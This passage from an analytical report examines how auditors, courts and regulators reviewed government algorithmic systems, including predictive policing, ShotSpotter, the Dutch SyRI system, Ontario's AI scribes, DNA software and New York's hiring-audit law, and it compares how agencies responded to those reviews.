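Older cases from the United States and the Netherlands show how agencies responded when reviewers had different powers and when agencies had less to lose. From about 2011, Los Angeles police used two programs to predict crime. PredPol forecast which areas, 500 feet on each side, were most likely to have a crime during a shift. Operation LASER included a list of "chronic offenders" for officers to watch. Analysts gave people points for factors such as gang membership, being on parole and previous violent crimes, plus one point every time an officer stopped and questioned them. People on the list could therefore gain points because the list had drawn officers' attention to them.

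The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, obtained and publicised records about the programs. In 2018 the city's Board of Police Commissioners asked its inspector general to review the programs. The board is made up of civilians whom the mayor appoints to set police department policy. Unlike most audit offices, the inspector general therefore reported to a body that could order changes.

The inspector general's March 2019 *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* found that 44% of the people on the chronic offender list had no more than one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest for a gun crime. Police stations had applied the list's criteria inconsistently. The inspector general couldn't tell whether PredPol reduced crime, partly because the records of how long officers had spent in the predicted areas were unreliable.

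The department suspended the list in August 2018, while the review was under way, and ended Operation LASER in April 2019, a month after the report. It ended PredPol in April 2020, but the police chief, Michel Moore, attributed that decision to the budget pressures of the pandemic rather than to the review. The inspector general's review may have made PredPol easy to cut, since nobody could show that it worked, but it is impossible to know whether the department would have dropped it without the pandemic.

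The review never tested whether PredPol's forecasts were accurate. In 2023, the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 of the program's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police, and fewer than 1 in 200 matched. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, was about to close. SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detection system ShotSpotter, took on some of its staff and technology.

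### ShotSpotter in Chicago and New York

ShotSpotter uses microphones on rooftops and lampposts to listen for gunfire. When several microphones pick up a bang, the software calculates where it came from by comparing when the sound reached each one, and classifies it as a probable gunshot or something else, such as a firework. A company employee checks the recording before police receive an alert. Officers then arrive expecting to meet someone with a gun, so a false alert can endanger anyone there.

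Chicago's inspector general, an official outside the police department, reviewed ShotSpotter in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Between January 2020 and May 2021, ShotSpotter sent police 50,176 alerts. Officers found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1%. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, had reached a similar result from city records three months earlier. The inspector general also found that some officers cited frequent alerts in an area as a reason for stopping or searching people there.

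The company, by contrast, said that ShotSpotter was 97% accurate, and it had hired a consultancy, Edgeworth Analytics, to audit the claim. Edgeworth's calculation relied on police customers to report mistakes, so an alert that led officers to an empty street could count as correct if nobody complained. But an empty street doesn't prove that the alert was false, because the person who fired may have driven away, or officers may have missed a cartridge case in the dark. The true accuracy probably lies between 9% and 97%, too wide a range to be much use. A tester could narrow it by firing blanks and setting off fireworks at known times and places, just as the National Physical Laboratory sends volunteers past cameras.

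Chicago's inspector general had no power to end the ShotSpotter contract, which the city had extended to 2023 before the review came out. Little changed until Brandon Johnson, who had promised to get rid of ShotSpotter, was elected mayor in 2023. He announced in February 2024 that the city would drop the system, though most of the city council wanted to keep it. The city shut it off in September 2024, about three years after the review.

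New York City's elected comptroller audited the police department's contract with the same company and published the results in June 2024. In the months sampled, between 8% and 20% of alerts led officers to a confirmed shooting. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts and confirmed 13% of them. Even if only one officer went to each alert, officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they couldn't confirm. The company mostly met the contract's performance target, but the target covered only the detection of real gunshots and did not penalise the company for false alarms.

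New York City's comptroller recommended that the police department thoroughly evaluate ShotSpotter before renewing the contract. The department defended the system and renewed the contract for three years in December 2024. The comptroller has to register city contracts, but can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as a lack of funds, and not because a product works badly.

Chicago and New York are the closest thing in these cases to a controlled comparison. Two independent reviewers, one in each city, examined ShotSpotter and found similar confirmation rates, and neither could order a change. Chicago dropped the system, while New York kept it. The obvious difference is that Chicago elected a mayor, Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against ShotSpotter. The Chicago review may have helped his side by giving it a number to quote, but in neither city was a review enough on its own to end the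 system's use.

It isn't clear which city made the better choice. An alert can bring an ambulance to a shooting victim nobody has reported, but officers who are chasing alerts can't answer other calls. The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares estimated that police took nearly two minutes longer to reach 911 callers after Chicago introduced ShotSpotter. Neither review weighed these effects against each other, so the audit alone didn't give a mayor enough evidence to decide.

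### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from different agencies, including work, tax, benefit and housing records, to identify the people most likely to be committing fraud. A 2014 law authorised it, and authorities used it in a few mostly poor neighbourhoods. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could otherwise learn how to avoid detection.

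A group of civil rights organisations and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union later joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had not revealed how the model worked or which indicators it used, so neither the court nor the people affected could check whether it discriminated. The court declared that the relevant part of the law had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

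Lack of access usually prevents a reviewer from proving a fault, but the court treated it as a reason to stop SyRI, without measuring how often the system was wrong. This approach is powerful for security AI, where secrecy is common, but it would stop a secret system that works well as surely as one that works badly, unless the agency let a cleared reviewer examine it.

The government also lost little by giving up SyRI. The newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that the system hadn't yet caught a single fraudster. A system that police credited with thousands of arrests would have been much harder to give up.

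A new Dutch law on data-sharing partnerships, which critics called "Super SyRI", took effect in March 2025. It lets public bodies and some private ones pool information to fight organised crime and fraud, and it contains more safeguards than the old law. The ruling ended SyRI for good and probably improved the rules for what followed, but it did not settle whether later systems would make fewer errors.

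### Comparing the responses

| System | Who found the fault | Who could compel a change | What changed | Time from the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Police National Database | National Physical Laboratory | Police chiefs' council, Home Office, data regulator, courts | Higher threshold, then a return to the lower one; replacement due from 2027 | Reversed the next month; nearly three years to the replacement |
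| Los Angeles offender list | Campaigners, then the inspector general | Police commissioners, police chief | Police ended it | One month (suspended before the review came out) |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | Inspector general, who found no proof that it worked | Police commissioners, police chief | Police ended it | 13 months |
| ShotSpotter in Chicago | Campaigners, then the inspector general | Mayor | City ended the contract | About three years |
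| ShotSpotter in New York | Comptroller | Mayor, police department | Police renewed the contract for three years | No change by the renewal, six months later |
| SyRI in the Netherlands | Court, after campaigners sued | The same court | System ended | At once, but nearly two years after the lawsuit began |

Agencies changed fastest when the reviewer could order the change or reported directly to someone who could. The Dutch court's ruling stopped SyRI, and the Los Angeles inspector general worked for the commissioners who controlled police policy. When the reviewer could only publish findings, the result depended on politics. This fits the argument that accountability requires a sanction, but six outcomes are far too few to prove it.

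Power is only part of the explanation. The UK's police chiefs had full authority over the threshold and changed it within weeks, then reversed the change because it removed three-quarters of the results. The systems that agencies abandoned quickly were ones that few people inside the agency would miss. Reviewers who want a correction to last may therefore need to measure what the system's users will lose. If the laboratory's findings had included an estimate of how many correct matches would be lost at each threshold, the council could have chosen a compromise at the start.

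Public knowledge seems to have mattered too. Campaigners had publicised the problems in Los Angeles, Chicago and the Netherlands before an official body ruled on them. In the Police National Database case, nobody outside government knew about the fault, and the police could reverse the correction without having to defend it. Once the findings were public, the government promised an inspection and asked for views on a new law the same day, and the regulator demanded an explanation the next day. Publicity doesn't guarantee change, as New York shows, and an agency can act on a fault before the public hears of it. Essex Police, for example, paused its live cameras over accuracy and bias risks before the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) described the regulator's audit.

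In most cases, the agency ended the system rather than repairing it. That prevents further errors by the system, but it is little evidence of whether scrutiny makes AI work better. Officers in Los Angeles still decided where to patrol and whom to watch, and could have made the same mistakes without software. Finding out whether fewer people were wrongly stopped would require comparing stops before and after the system ended, which none of these reviews did.

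### What case histories cannot show

Faults that nobody discovers cannot be studied. If reviewers found one serious fault in five, and agencies corrected most of those they heard about, a collection of cases would make scrutiny look very successful even though over four-fifths of the faults had survived. The Police National Database case would look like a slow success if journalists had not seen the council's documents. The public would know only that a laboratory found a bias and that the Home Office bought new software, and not that the threshold had been raised and the change then reversed.

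Collections of famous cases also leave out faults that were corrected quietly and faults that agencies avoided because they expected a review. A vendor may fix a fault the week a tester reports it, and neither has much reason to tell anyone. Because these collections over-represent scandals, they could make scrutiny look less effective than it is.

When a system changes after a review, something else may have caused the change. An election, a pandemic or an expiring contract can produce the result that a reviewer recommended. Chicago's debate over ShotSpotter intensified after March 2021, when a police officer answering an alert shot dead a 13-year-old boy, Adam Toledo. The timing of a change gives some indication of its cause. The UK police chiefs raised their threshold as soon as they heard the laboratory's findings, and it is hard to think of another reason for doing so. A cancellation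 three years after a review, under a new mayor, is much weaker evidence that the review had an effect.

A case also cannot show what would have happened without the reviewer. Los Angeles might have kept its offender list for another decade, or the campaigners might have forced the department to drop it anyway. A better method would be to take every finding a reviewer made in a given year, including the dull ones, and record what the agency had done about each a few years later. Audit offices already keep such records for their own recommendations.

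## What audit offices and regulators find when they examine many systems

Audit offices and data protection regulators often decide what to examine before anyone knows whether it will become a scandal, so their reports show the ordinary state of government AI better than famous cases do. But the reports mostly describe how agencies manage their systems, and few measure how often a system is wrong.

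### How an audit office works

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) sets out each step of its audit. The auditors' objective was to find out whether the ministry responsible for digital services had effective processes for adopting AI. To judge this, they set nine criteria based on the law, government policies and good practice elsewhere. The ministry's senior managers reviewed the criteria and agreed they were suitable.

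Between January and November 2025 the auditors interviewed officials, read strategies and vendors' bids, and checked which AI websites staff visited. They also compared a selection of AI projects from the previous five years against the government's directive on responsible AI. Managers had to confirm in writing that they had handed over everything that could significantly affect the findings. The auditors reported to the legislature in May 2026, with ten recommendations and the officials' reply to each. They plan to check progress after two years.

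Auditors mostly find what their criteria cover. Ontario's nine criteria cover strategy, governance, adoption targets, security, staffing and training. They address accuracy only indirectly, through the directive's requirement that ministries use AI systems that are "reliable and valid". An auditor using these criteria will learn a lot about a ministry's planning but may never find out how often its software makes mistakes.

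### Four audits from 2026

EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) is the widest of the year's audits. Twelve members of EUROSAI, the European organisation of state audit offices, took part, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Israel, which led the work. They voted on nine topics and wrote more than 92 shared questions to compare countries, though not every office got an answer to every question.

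Fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget. All had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Every country was short of AI experts. Many reported that AI had made government more productive, but they did not consistently monitor their projects, and they tended to measure efficiency rather than risk or the quality of the results. A government in this position would struggle to notice a malfunction. The auditors compared how well prepared each country was and did not estimate how many systems were malfunctioning.

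Six of the 12 offices had published national reports when the joint report came out in March 2026. One more planned to publish by the end of the year, and five had not confirmed that they would.

In Ontario, auditors found that 12,000 government staff had visited about 400 AI websites in five months, and that a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of them unsafe. The province had approved only one chatbot, which accounted for 6% of staff use. Only 3% of staff had completed the government's training on AI.

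The finding closest to security AI concerns face-matching software that will confirm people's identity when they register for online services. The vendor had tested it on 214 people, a group it described in its own report as "too small". A later test of whether the software could detect fakes covered only two age groups. The ministry had not challenged either test. Even if the software had made no mistakes with the 214 people, the error rate for a group making up a tenth of them could still have been as high as about 13%.

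The third audit covered the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and was done by its watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). In September 2026 TIGTA reported that four of the five AI uses it looked at had no record of testing (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS staff told the inspectors that they had checked the quality of the data but had not prioritised writing the checks down. Five cases are too few to generalise from. If TIGTA had drawn them at random from a long list, the share of all IRS AI systems with testing records could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

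The IRS promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems it was already running. The federal deadline had passed in April, and agencies are supposed to stop using systems that do not comply. Unless the IRS had obtained waivers, it seems to have kept using some of these systems for months without finishing the required assessments.

The fourth set of audits dealt with police. In August 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published the results of its audits of facial recognition at five forces in England and Wales. Winson, in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*, lists five areas that needed improvement:

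- senior oversight and training;
- staff's understanding of their own roles;
- records of what personal information a force uses and shares;
- the source of images for retrospective searches, and how long forces keep them;
- checks on accuracy and bias.

Police forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when searching databases, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This may be because live cameras have attracted most of the lawsuits and protests, although the ICO's figures can't show why. One force first tried facial recognition in 2015, but a decade later the regulator had to tell it to mention searches of the Police National Database in its facial recognition policy, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.

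The ICO was fairly satisfied after its first audit, of South Wales and Gwent police in August 2025, as the title of Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* indicates. The Home Office already knew by then that the software for searching the national database was biased, but the ICO did not learn of this until that November. A regulator that relies on an agency's policies and training records is unlikely to find this kind of fault on its own.

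### Missing paperwork and wrong results

The main findings of the four audits show how rarely auditors report that a system gave wrong answers.

| Audit | Main findings | Findings that a system gave wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| EUROSAI, 12 countries (one finding per topic in the summary) | 9 | 0 |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 10 | 1 |
| TIGTA on the IRS, as described by Bracken | 2 | 0 |
| ICO on five police forces, as described by Winson | 5 | 0 |
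| Total | 26 | 1 |

The count is crude, because one finding may cover a whole country and another a single web browser. Some of the other 25 findings are not strictly about paperwork. In Ontario, five concern weak checks on products before the government bought or launched them, three concern staff using unapproved websites or unsafe settings, and one concerns gaps in the province's AI strategy. All 25 describe problems that make errors more likely or harder to notice, rather than observed errors.

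Findings about missing documents can still be useful. If nobody recorded a test, a new manager can't repeat it after the software changes, and an auditor can't tell whether it was done carefully. But an agency can often resolve these findings just by writing the documents. The IRS could satisfy the auditor with excellent testing records for all five systems without correcting any wrong answers.

The only finding of wrong results concerns AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave vendors two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals read the resulting notes. All 20 products that the agency later approved had made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses, and 17 left out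 key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Supply Ontario approved them because accuracy hardly affected the score. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, compared with 159 for a vendor's presence in Ontario. A vendor needed 371 points to pass, and one that scored zero for accuracy, bias and security could still have earned up to 407.

The evaluators had already written down these mistakes when the Auditor General of Ontario's staff read their comments. The auditors published them about a year after doctors could start buying the products. As with the Police National Database, the people in charge had gone ahead after testers found the fault. An auditor who reads old test results can be almost as useful as one who runs new tests, as long as somebody has tested the system and kept the results.

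Two recordings are too few to show how often a scribe makes mistakes in a real doctor's office. The results may also make the products look better than they are, because vendors ran the software out of the evaluators' sight and could have submitted the best of several attempts. The vendors did sign a statement that they had not edited the notes. Doctors are supposed to check the notes, but the software doesn't require them to confirm that they have.

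The Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine individual systems against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy and computer security in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Three met all the requirements. The six that failed included a police system that predicted where crime was likely, which the police had not checked for bias. The audit is more informative than a survey of national strategies because it shows which safeguards each system lacked, but it does not show how many of the police system's predictions were wrong. In 2024, the court counted 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies and found that the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

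Reviewers find more direct evidence of harm when they look at what officials did with a system's output. The UK police inspectorate did this for retrospective facial recognition in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence, and in a small number of cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they acted inappropriately. Some users had also searched with pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. The ICO had called for better training in August, but the inspectors could describe what happened where training was lacking.

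### Five years of decisions in Barcelona

An auditor can go further and examine every decision a system contributed to. Galdón-Clavell (2026) did this in *Applied and Filtered* for Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy.

An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and an analyst there turns it into search terms and filters. A commercial platform called TalentClue returns a list of matching candidates. The analyst picks a shortlist from that list, and the employer decides whom to interview and hire. Software and human judgement are so closely mixed that an auditor who tested TalentClue alone would learn little about how the agency treats people.

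Overall, women made up 51.5% of the agency's registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The agency looked less fair when Galdón-Clavell compared shortlisting rates by type of job. The last column of the table divides the women's rate by the men's. US employment regulators treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign, though Spanish and EU law set no such threshold.

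| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for the worst-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for the rest. They were also matched with lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of the 20 economic sectors. The records included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or somebody may simply have removed them from the data.

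The figures don't prove discrimination. The records contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% don't give gender. Because the same person can appear in many records, the statistical tests probably make the differences look more certain than they are. The reassuring overall figure is also uncertain, since the agency doesn't systematically find out which candidates employers hire.

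Galdón-Clavell also could not tell whether the gaps came from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. TalentClue's owner would not tell even the agency how the platform matches people to jobs. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. If the agency had kept a log of searches, an auditor could have settled the most serious question fairly quickly.

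The gap in shortlisting between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for both sexes also fell by about half, which alone would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's chances relative to men's seem to have improved too. An auditor who looked only at 2017 would have given the agency a much worse report than one who looked only at 2022. The study was published almost four years after the last record and reports no response from the agency.

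Tax agencies have an advantage in checking their models, because every examination of a tax return ends with a decision on whether the tax owed should change. In an earlier report, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) used these results to check the models that choose which returns the IRS examines. According to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes, a high percentage of the examinations led to no change, which makes them the equivalent of false alerts. That percentage doesn't measure how many cheats the models missed. Estimating that requires the IRS to also examine some returns chosen at random.

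A police auditor could review a year of retrospective searches and check, for each match, whether officers pursued it, what other evidence they found, and whether it identified the right person. That would require complete search records, which the UK inspectorate found police did not always keep.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that the IRS's data on its chatbots' performance were too unreliable for it to determine whether the chatbots were working properly (Bramwell, 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). A wrong answer from a chatbot could lead someone to file an incorrect tax return (Cohn, 2026, *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*).

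### What outsiders can learn from a public register

Some governments publish lists of their AI systems so that anyone can examine them. Canada's first federal register, released in November 2025, covers 409 systems at 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry. The register describes what each system does, who uses it, who developed it, what data it uses and whether it involves personal information.

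A journalist can use the register to learn that a system exists and which company to ask about it. Comparing the register with published contracts might also reveal systems that a department has left out. But the entries include little about how staff are trained, how much discretion they have to overrule the software, or how uncertain its results are. Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes AI look like reliable equipment rather than a source of decisions that people might want to challenge.

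They also report that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but these systems may still affect the public. The register classifies systems by their main users, so a tool that helped a border officer decide whom to question would presumably count as internal, even though its mistakes would affect travellers.

Das and colleagues studied the register's wording, not the systems themselves, so they can't say whether the entries are accurate. Some of their criticisms would also be hard to address in a list. Canada has a separate impact assessment for automated decisions, and a register that explained how 409 systems work in practice might be too long for anyone to read. A few extra fields would help more, such as the date of the last independent test, who carried it out, and the error rates for different groups.

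Australia requires less detail. Since February 2025, most of its federal agencies have had to publish a statement explaining why and broadly how they use AI, how they monitor it, and how they protect the public. The defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Outsiders can check whether an agency has published a statement and kept it up to date. But the statement describes the agency's general approach and need not name individual systems, so it offers very little help to someone who suspects that software mistreated them.

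Public lists can also omit a large share of an agency's AI uses. The IRS had 126 active uses in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. The remaining 61 match FedScoop's count from the Treasury's public inventory. GAO found that even the IRS's internal list was incomplete. In the Netherlands, the Court of Audit found in 2024 that only about 5% of the systems it had counted were in the national algorithm register.

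Omissions of this kind will be common for security AI, and sometimes justified. An audit office with access to the full list could publish how many systems an agency has withheld, why, and how many of them have been tested. People could then judge how much remains hidden without learning anything that would help a criminal.

### What agencies do with recommendations

Agencies accept nearly all audit recommendations. The five police forces accepted or partly accepted all 107 of the ICO's recommendations. The IRS agreed with all eight that the GAO made in March 2026, according to Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts*. In Ontario, officials accepted nine of the ten recommendations and part of the tenth. Because agencies rejected none of these 125 recommendations outright, acceptance is a poor measure of whether anything will change.

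Ontario's published replies show that an agency can agree with auditors' recommendations while committing to very little. The auditors recommended that vendors be required to demonstrate their software live. Supply Ontario agreed but promised only to "consider" it. The auditors also recommended that AI scribes require doctors to confirm that they have checked the notes. Supply Ontario agreed only to find out whether this was feasible for future purchases.

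The agency refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight when scoring bids, saying the current weight was appropriate. It did agree to set minimum scores, which could work better than extra weight because a vendor could no longer make up for a zero with points from other criteria. But in its reply, the agency mentioned minimums only for security and privacy controls. The auditors did not explicitly recommend that it retest the 20 products it had already approved.

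Other officials have reported quick action. The Ontario ministry says it has blocked high-risk AI websites, and that about 23,000 staff now use the approved chatbot each month. The IRS says it has already adopted standard procedures for checking its data. No auditor has verified the Ontario claims, and the IRS's record suggests some caution. Two recommendations from an earlier TIGTA report, *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated*, were still open in November 2025. One was to restrict staff access to outside AI sites, much as Ontario's auditors later told the ministry to do. The other was to move faster in setting up a system for governing AI.

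The GAO finds that agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of its recommendations across all subjects within four years. That is higher than the 50% in the invented example of 1,000 faults, but many of these recommendations are for a plan, a policy or a record. The GAO's eight recommendations for the IRS, for example, include a workforce plan and better quality control of the AI inventory. An agency can carry out recommendations like these without its systems making fewer mistakes.

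Police forces that were not audited have even less reason to act than those that were. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants all forces to follow its recommendations, but it audited five, and England and Wales have 43 local forces. It could issue orders if a later check found the same problems.

Auditors could find out whether their work reduces errors by repeating a measurement. Ontario's auditors are due to review the AI scribes again in about 2028. They could test the approved products on new recordings of the same difficulty, this time with an evaluator in the room, and count how many products still write down the wrong drug.

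## How thorough the audits themselves are

American crime laboratories audit their DNA software before using it in criminal cases, and an official standard specifies what the audit must cover. In April 2026, researchers reported that an audit can meet every requirement of this standard and still leave the software's reliability in doubt.

### DNA software in criminal cases

When several people have handled a gun, a swab from it picks up a mixture of their DNA. Probabilistic genotyping software estimates whether a particular suspect contributed to the mixture. An analyst enters the DNA data from the swab and the suspect, and an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data if the suspect contributed divided by their probability if a stranger contributed instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are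 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed, and a ratio far below 1 suggests the suspect did not.

Each laboratory has to test the software itself before using it on real cases. The 2020 standard for this testing, ASB 018, is meant to help laboratories identify which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, so that they can refuse the rest. In one federal case, the court counted compliance with such standards in favour of letting the jury see the software's results.

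Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined five published audits of STRmix, which its makers say 91 American laboratories use. The audits came from four laboratories, three of which belong to law enforcement agencies. The researchers listed everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, read any ambiguity in the laboratory's favour, and searched each report for passages that satisfied the requirements. All five audits passed, but they repeatedly fell short of the standard's own aims. Three of the audits were older than the standard, so those laboratories could have complied without changing anything.

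The most serious gap is in how the audits test the analyst's work. In one New York City audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and in several of these the software wrongly excluded a real contributor. Two other laboratories avoided the problem by giving the software the correct number, which an analyst on a real case doesn't know. The New York report said a trained analyst would notice odd results and correct them, but nobody tested whether analysts do. The Home Office defends its searches of custody photographs in much the same way.

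The laboratories also didn't say in advance how many errors they would accept. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly pointed to as many as 1.3% of people who had not contributed DNA and missed as many as 16% of those who had. The state police concluded it had performed "as expected". An earlier New York report said some false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". None of the four laboratories used the errors to decide which kinds of sample to refuse.

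The standard's wording allows all this because it requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of miscounting contributors, which they can do with very little testing. Maryland used one four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave the same answer, while New York used eight samples of different sizes. In all five audits, the laboratories tested accuracy in the standard's narrow sense only on single-person DNA samples, which are among the easiest to analyse.

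This is better evidence about standards than about outside auditors, because the laboratories were auditing software they wanted to use. In Colorado, the developer seems to have done at least part of the work. Five reports are also a small sample of the hundred or so that Jin and colleagues think exist. An inspector might read the standard more strictly than they did, and two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving DNA software. Their study shows that a judge can't infer much from a laboratory's statement that it complied, but it doesn't show that STRmix is unreliable.

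### Compulsory audits of hiring software

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* made New York the first city in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial algorithms. It is therefore the best evidence of what happens when a government makes audits compulsory, although it covers employers rather than police forces or armies.

Since July 2023, employers that use software to screen candidates have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex or racial group by the rate for the most-selected group, much as the Barcelona study did for women and men. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, although US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

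Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because it applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. US federal agencies could use the "principal basis" wording to reach a similar conclusion about their own rules.

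Several auditors interviewed for a related study said that some employers paid for an audit and kept it private. Employers had good reason to do this, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate sue, while the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day and the city has rarely enforced the law. The published audits are therefore probably the more favorable ones. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8, but auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8.

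Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits from 44 reports, all they could find by November 2024. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if any one of them is below 0.8.

### What the hiring audits left out

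In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some candidates. Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose software selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 500 candidates didn't state their sex. If those 500 were all women and the software rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

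Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many candidates were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would have been below 0.8. When they assumed, more realistically, that the missing candidates had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules forbid auditors from filling the gaps with inferred race or sex. The rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect.

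Many audits also did not measure how employers used the software. For software that scores candidates, the law requires auditors to calculate the share of each group that scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% learns little from this, because two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

An employer may also rely on pooled records from other companies that use the same product, so its audit may include few or none of its own candidates. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of real candidates' records. In at least one case, the scores came from a random number generator, so they could not be used to measure how the software treats anyone.

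### Who checks the auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by waiting for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the department's work. The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

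Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the 32 companies came from university researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits. (Timko and Schmidt were writing for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.) The review therefore left out employers that had published nothing, even though they needed checking more.

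The department told the comptroller that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. But reviews that miss most violations can't provide much evidence of whether violations are widespread. The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the comptroller had found.

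### Suppliers' reports on their own products

Governments also rely on self-reporting for their own AI. A state audit in August 2026 found that New York City still depends on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The agencies often depend on suppliers to describe what those tools do.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form that the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public bodies, created for suppliers. It has 23 open questions on topics such as the product's purpose, training data and performance. The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers scored the forms separately on a three-point scale and then settled their disagreements.

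The suppliers were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got full marks for this. But 21 forms included no performance results. Most of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Suppliers who gave numbers tended not to describe the test. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which means little unless the reader knows what questions the testers asked. None of the suppliers had used a public dataset that would let a buyer compare products.

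Some of the suppliers interviewed saw the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable list. Others feared that competitors could use public records requests to obtain anything suppliers told a government. Many had also built their products on another company's model and didn't know what data it was trained on, so they couldn't disclose this even if the form were compulsory.

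Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are useful for starting a conversation but not for judging quality. This seems right, because a buyer can see from a blank answer what to ask next, and has the most power to insist on an answer before signing the contract. The researchers worked closely with the coalition, which could have made them more lenient, but their scores are harsh. They also had more expertise than most purchasing officials, who would probably find it even harder to spot what was missing.

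### What each kind of access reveals

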